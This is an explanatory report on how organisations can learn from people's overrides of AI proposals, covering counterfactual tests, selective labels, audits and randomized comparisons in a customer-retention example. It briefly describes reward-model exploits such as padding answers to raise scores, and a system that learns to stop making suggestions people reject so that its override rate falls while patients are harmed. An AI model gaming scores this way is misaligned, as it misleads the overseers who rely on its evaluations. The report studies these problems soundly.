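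Comparing decisions requires many similar cases, so it can't be used to check the reason for a closure that happened only once. It also can't detect a reason that is wrong but consistently applied. If the reviewer rejected every customer from that country and said so, her decisions would match her stated reason.

### Changing only the named feature

Another check is to change only the feature the reviewer named and ask her again. For account C, the company can show her the same customer with the complaint settled. If she still rejects the email, she has a reason other than the complaint.

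*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for reward models. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to generate explanations of why a reward model scored one answer higher than another.

1. The explainer proposes several reasons, such as that the better answer breaks a process into ordered steps.
2. Another language model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
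3. The reward model scores both new versions. A reason passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
4. Training teaches the explainer to prefer reasons that pass to plausible ones that don't.

The researchers tested three versions of the explainer with three reward models, on pairs of answers the explainer hadn't seen. The table gives the range of results.

| Source of the reasons | Reasons that passed both tests |
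|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 19% to 23% |
| GPT-4o | 35% to 38% |
| The explainer before step 4 | 25% to 40% |
| The explainer after step 4 | 38% to 48% |

Training on the test results helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one of the two tests. The rewriting may have caused some of those failures, but a fluent explanation from a language model still needs checking as much as one from a person.

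The explanations also helped improve the reward models. For one of them, He and colleagues found six tricks that raised an answer's score without improving it, such as padding it or repeating the user's own details. They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse answer used one of these tricks. Its accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations accounted for only a small part of the gain.

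People are harder to test this way than reward models, which don't remember the last question. The reviewer will remember account C and may repeat her original reason to seem consistent. The company could wait a few weeks, then mix the altered account in with ordinary proposals under an invented name and make sure nobody sends the email.

The test can also miss a real reason. Suppose the reviewer objects both to the complaint and to the discount that account C received last month, and would reject the email for either one. She will still reject it after the complaint is settled, and the company may wrongly decide that the complaint never mattered. The company can avoid this mistake by adding a complaint to an account that she would otherwise approve. But no such test can show whether a reason ought to count. If she rejects account M again after the company changes everything but the owner's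 nationality, the test has confirmed that nationality is her real reason, even though it is a bad one.

### Showing people what the system inferred

The system can also state its own inference in words and let the person correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films.

A language model first listed reasons why someone might choose one option over another, then condensed them into ten qualities. For films, these included emotional depth and humour. A preference model then learned how much each person cared about each quality:

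$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; -\sum_{t} \log \sigma\left(u_t^{\top}\theta\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ holds the person's weight for each quality, and $u_t$ is the difference in qualities between the chosen and rejected options in choice $t$. The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar{\theta}$, which comes from the person's corrections, and $\mu$ sets how strongly those corrections count.

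Everyone made 20 choices. In the group that did nothing else, the ten qualities predicted choices more accurately than ten random combinations of features did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The other groups also saw three of the system's inferences after each choice. Some people could keep or remove each inference, while others could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The table shows how much these corrections changed accuracy compared with predictions based only on choices, using the same ten qualities.

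| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Move along a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Three of the four changes were clear improvements, and the small drop was probably noise. But in all four cases people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections. The film group that could only keep or remove inferences preferred a summary that predicted their choices no better than the original. When a reviewer confirms one of the system's inferences, the company learns that it sounds right to her, but still has to test it on her later decisions.

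For dilemmas, predictions were most accurate when corrections were given less weight than in the live experiment. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that corrections helped most when people had made only a few choices. Both results support combining a stated reason with a person's decisions as evidence, and giving the reason less weight as decisions accumulate. This approach suits reasons that recur, but Account A's holiday would not appear among ten general qualities. The reviewer also can't correct an inference that the system never shows her.

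People who are shown an inference about themselves may also remove it when it is true. Suppose the system shows the reviewer an inference that she tends to reject customers from the owner's country. She may remove it because she is ashamed of it or sincerely believes it is false. If the system then accepts her correction, the company loses its best evidence of the problem. The company should keep a record of removed inferences and let someone else compare them with her decisions.

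The company can also look for such patterns across all its reviewers. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Movva and co-authors (2025), who label features in existing datasets of people's judgements. Labelling the override log in this way might reveal a preference that nobody had written down, such as rejecting customers from one country. A manager would then have to decide whether the preference reflects a legitimate difference between customers. If it doesn't, developers should keep the affected decisions out of the training data until someone has reviewed them again, because deleting only the written reasons would leave the same pattern in the clicks.

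## Measuring whether later decisions improve

Suppose the software company adds the closure calendar, writes the exception for schools and stores its reviewers' other reasons as lessons. Reviewers rejected 12% of the system's proposals before these changes and reject 6% afterwards. The system may now make half as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be missing more of them.

### Why a falling override rate proves little

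To find out, the company runs a blind audit. Someone who doesn't know which version of the system made each proposal, or what the reviewer decided, judges a random sample. Among the proposals that reviewers had accepted, the audit finds that 2% were wrong before the changes and 8% afterwards. If every rejection was correct, the figures for 1,000 proposals are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that reviewers rejected | 120 | 60 |
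| Wrong proposals that reviewers accepted | 17.6 | 75.2 |
| All wrong proposals | 137.6 | 135.2 |
| Share of wrong proposals that reviewers caught | 87% | 44% |

The system's error rate has fallen only from 13.8% to 13.5%. Overrides halved because reviewers caught fewer errors, and customers now receive more than four times as many wrong emails.

The general formula is

$$e = c\,r + m\,(1 - r)$$

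where $e$ is the system's error rate, $r$ is the override rate, $c$ is the share of rejections that were correct, and $m$ is the share of accepted proposals that were wrong. The table assumes that $c$ is 1. If fewer than 96% of rejections were correct in both periods, the system actually got worse. The audit should therefore include some rejected proposals too.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score and a recommendation for a random selection of bail hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. But seeing the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly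 because they called for cash bail too often.

More overrides can also accompany better decisions. In the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, people who saw the algorithm that was most accurate by itself overrode it 19.7% of the time and made 76.2% of their decisions correctly. People who saw an algorithm designed to complement what they knew overrode it 25.6% of the time and made 81.6% correctly.

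The override rate can change even when the system doesn't. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students received eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who didn't, and slightly more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%). The requirement raised the overall rejection rate from about 27% to about 37%, and the extra rejections were mostly right. A company that starts asking for reasons when it installs a new version could mistake this effect for a fault in that version.

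Finally, overrides disappear when the system stops making the suggestions that people reject. Singh and colleagues imagine clinicians who refer too few patients to heart specialists and reject the software's suggestions to refer more. The software learns to suggest fewer referrals, so the override rate falls and its model of the clinicians fits them better. Patients who needed a specialist get worse, but the override log contains nothing that links this to the missing suggestions.

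*Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes measures for AI-assisted home searches, recommends tracking how often people open the system's explanations as well as how often they override it. People who accept nearly everything and open almost none of the explanations probably aren't checking the system's suggestions. This warning sign is easy to track, although a reviewer who knows a customer well may not need the explanation.

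### The missing outcome

An audit depends on the auditor's judgement, so the company would rather know which decisions worked out. But if the reviewer rejects the email to account M, the company learns whether the customer stays without it, and never whether the customer would have stayed if it had sent the email.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him. Because the judge chose whom to release, the released defendants' record is a poor guide to how those kept in jail would have behaved.

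The gap affects some comparisons more than others. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender whose loan officers approved or refused each application. If a new AI system would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the lender can look up whether the borrower repaid. If the system would approve a loan that the officer refused, the lender has no repayment record to check because the loan was never made.

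The missing outcome can be estimated from similar cases if the reviewer used only recorded information, but reviewers often override because of unrecorded context. Suppose the system proposes emails to 100 accounts with identical records. The reviewer accepts 80, and eight of those customers leave. She rejects 20, and one of those customers leaves. The company wants to know how many of the 20 would have left if it had sent the emails anyway.

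| Why she rejected the 20 emails | Customers who left without the email | Customers who would have left with it |
|---|---|---|
| The offices were closed, so the email would have changed nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The customers had complaints, and a discount would have annoyed them | 1 | 5 |
| She misjudged them, and the discount would have kept them all | 1 | 0 |

The company's records are the same in all three cases. Extrapolating from the 80 similar accounts would give an estimate of two customers, which is wrong in each case. Without further assumptions, the number could be anything from 0 to 20, so emailing all 100 accounts could have lost the company between eight and 28 customers. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range if she kept rejecting a fifth of the proposals. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only ranges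 when the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks, and even those require particular ways of counting errors.

Stated reasons help a little. If the reviewer recorded "office closed" for all 20 accounts, the company could compare them with closed offices that did receive an email. But if reviewers always reject emails to closed offices, the company has no such offices to use for comparison. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume every case had some chance of receiving the decision whose outcome is missing (here, sending the email).

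McLaughlin and Spiess add that even complete knowledge of the outcomes wouldn't be enough to choose the best system. A proposal affects a customer only if it changes what the reviewer does. Suppose a new version corrects 50 wrong proposals in every 1,000, but she would have rejected 45 of those anyway. Only five final decisions improve. The company also can't use her responses to the old version to predict how she will treat the new one, because people respond to a system's whole pattern of proposals. If the new version is usually right, she may check it less carefully and accept mistakes she would once have caught.

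### Ways to test a change

The quickest test is to run the old and new versions on the same saved inputs and count how often each matches the reviewer's correction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that tests every new version this way, on real or simulated conversations. Only versions that do at least as well as the current one go on to a live trial, which can still reveal problems the first test missed, such as worse results for one group of customers.

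Replay supplies a real outcome only when the new version makes the same decision that people made at the time, so it provides the least evidence about the decisions that changed. It also can't show how the reviewer would have responded to a different proposal. The test can also easily become too lenient. If an engineer adds old closures to the calendar only for accounts where someone rejected an email, the new version will get those cases right, but the result won't show how it handles closures that nobody has entered. The company should fill in the calendar as it would have been on the day of each decision.

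A blind second review, like the audit above, covers accepted proposals as well as rejected ones. Auditing 200 accepted emails from each period would usually distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 8%. Unrecorded context is again a weakness. A second reviewer who sees only account A's logins will probably approve the email, and the audit will count a correct override as a mistake. He can judge the case first from the record alone, then again after seeing the evidence about the holiday but not his colleague's decision. Even so, two reviewers from the same company may share mistaken beliefs about customers.

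Random assignment deals with the missing outcomes more directly. The company can randomly assign each account to the old or new version, let reviewers override both, and compare the average profit per account. It doesn't need to know what would have happened if a rejected email had been sent, because the two groups of customers differ only by chance at the start.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this can work even when many outcomes are missing. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 arrestees in each group. $B$ is the unknown number in each group who would commit no new crime if released without cash bail. Random assignment makes $B$ about the same in both groups.

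| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and committed no crime | 600 | 630 |
| Released, and committed a crime | 100 | 90 |
| Had to post bail, but would have committed no crime | $B - 600$ | $B - 630$ |
| Wrong decisions (the previous two rows added together) | $B - 500$ | $B - 540$ |

We don't know $B$, so we can't calculate either error rate. But $B$ cancels when we subtract one total from the other, which shows that the recommendations prevented 40 errors. The method assumes that recommendations affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, which would not hold if the judge told arrestees their scores. This calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for different weights.

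To find out whether overrides help, the company can randomly choose some rejected emails and send them anyway, as the car-parts retailer did when it ignored its merchants' overrides in some stores. This is reasonable when the worst result is a wasted discount. It would be a bad idea for customers with open complaints, and a hospital couldn't give patients a drug their doctor had refused to prescribe. Such tests also need many cases. If 6% of customers leave when the company respects the rejection and 10% when it doesn't, the company needs about 720 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 overrides a month, that would take nearly three months even if every rejection could safely be included. Reviewers who discover that the company ignores some of their rejections may also become less careful.

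Where experiments are impossible, Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers. Their contraction method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because that judge's cases have the fewest missing outcomes. The algorithm picks which of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how often the remaining defendants fail to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge do. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. At the software company, a reviewer who handles only schools couldn't serve as the lenient judge in a comparison with the other reviewers.

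The company can also wait to see whether account M renews its contract, which would be some evidence of whether the override was sensible. But the renewal may be 11 months away, by which time the system will have changed, and the customer might have made the same choice either way. Singh and colleagues give a medical example of this last problem, in which a patient who goes to hospital while waiting to see a specialist might have needed to go even if treatment had started at once. Some outcomes are never recorded because patients change insurers or seek care elsewhere, and gradual decline is harder to observe than a hospital stay. Recorded outcomes may also omit part of what people care about, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes. A customer might renew because of a discount and still resent that nobody answered their complaint.

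### Isolating the effect of the reason

None of these tests shows whether the reasons caused the improvement. The company has also collected more overrides, and the new version might have improved just as much from the rejections alone. To separate the two effects, engineers can give the same overrides to three copies of the system.

1. The first copy receives only the labels, meaning each proposal and what the reviewer did instead.
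2. The second receives the labels and the true reasons.
3. The third receives the labels and shuffled reasons, so that account A's rejection might come with the reason for account C's.

The third copy is necessary because extra text can help even when it doesn't match the case. If the reasons keep mentioning schools and complaints, a copy can learn from them what to look for, whichever accounts they are attached to. So the three results are most useful together.

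| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True reasons do best, and the other two copies are about equal | The reasons helped because they matched the decisions |
| True and shuffled reasons do equally well, and both beat labels alone | The system learned general lessons from the text |
| True reasons and labels alone do equally well, and shuffled reasons do worse | True reasons added little, and false ones did harm |

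The reasons could still be useful if the second result occurred, because "Schools are always quiet in summer" is true and informative even when it sits beside a law firm's record. To test the link between reason and case more strictly, engineers can shuffle shorter reasons such as "customer type" or "open complaint", which mean little by themselves. They should also repeat the shuffling and any training several times, since the result of one run may be due to chance.

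All three copies must use overrides from a period when reviewers were giving reasons, because asking for a justification changes what people reject, as it did with the students in Tao and colleagues' study. If the first copy used last year's overrides, from before reviewers had to explain them, it would differ from the other two in its labels as well as in lacking reasons. The company can separately test whether asking for reasons is worthwhile by asking only a random half of its reviewers.

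Ye and Benton's comparison of comments with scores came close to this design, but language models wrote the comments, and the comparison didn't include a copy with shuffled comments.

The test cases should be new, and each reason needs cases of three kinds.

| Reason | Inside the scope | Just outside it | After it has expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A is closed until 17 August | Account A's logins are low on 12 August: no email | Another firm's logins fall that week, and its office is open: email | Account A's logins fall in October: email |
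| Schools are quiet in summer | A different school goes quiet in July: no email | A school goes quiet in March: email | A school has moved to year-round teaching and goes quiet in July: email |
| The customer has an open complaint | Another customer has one: no email | A customer has asked for a new feature: email | The company settled the complaint last month: email |

Engineers should report the three columns separately, because an average can hide differences between the copies. Suppose there are 100 cases of each kind. The copy with labels alone gets 60, 95 and 95 right, and the copy with reasons gets 95, 80 and 75. Both get 250 right in total, even though the copy with reasons has learned them and applies them too widely and for too long.

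Because all three copies decide the same cases, engineers comparing two copies only need to look at the cases where they disagree. If the copy with true reasons is right and the copy with shuffled reasons is wrong in 30 cases, and the reverse happens in 12, the difference is unlikely to be luck, because 42 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time.

### The reviewers' time

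Giving reasons takes reviewers two hours a month. In that time, they could judge about 250 more proposals, at 30 seconds each. A fair test should therefore give the first copy 250 extra labels. If that copy then does as well as the copy with reasons, the company could stop asking for reasons and show its reviewers more cases.

Reviewers may save little time by having fewer bad proposals to reject. Preventing 100 a month, at ten seconds per rejection, saves 17 minutes. Most of the benefit has to come from preventing mistakes that reviewers would have missed. If a wasted discount costs $100 and a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, preventing one such mistake a month pays for the two hours reviewers spend giving reasons. The company should also count the time spent turning reasons into rules and running audits. Auditing 400 emails at a minute each takes nearly seven hours, more than reviewers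 spend giving reasons in three months.

### What deployed systems report

A brief search found no report of the three-way comparison using people's own reasons in a deployed system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compares people who gave no feedback, corrected a text classifier's decisions, or corrected its explanations by changing which words it highlighted. It measures how feedback affected their trust in the system and how accurate they thought it was, but not whether the system's later decisions improved.

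*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest example, a customer-support system at Airbnb. Forty support agents handled more than 5,000 cases with it. For each case, the system suggested two replies, and the agent recorded which was better, whether they used it, and why, in their own words. The agents also marked which source documents were relevant and which were missing. Airbnb used this feedback to retrain the models that find documents and write replies, then tested them on later cases.

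| Measure | Original system | Retrained on separate, offline annotations | Retrained on agents' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Agents also used the system's replies 4.5% more often. Alone, that increase would have the same weakness as a falling override rate, but Zhao and colleagues also had people compare the two systems' replies directly. The people comparing them preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%.

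Agents gave feedback on about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who gave none. In a separate test with about 2,000 cases, waiting until after the conversation made little difference to the quality of most feedback. For feedback about missing documents, however, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of immediate entries and 63.9% of delayed ones. Facts that the system lacks, such as account A's holiday, may therefore be the most important to record immediately.

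The retrained models used several kinds of feedback together, so we can't attribute the improvement to the written reasons. Zhao and colleagues tested filtering out poor annotations and using only preferred replies that agents had sent, but didn't report results for a version without the reasons. Airbnb already has most of what it needs for the three-way comparison, and could retrain the reply-writing model once with the reasons removed and once with them shuffled.
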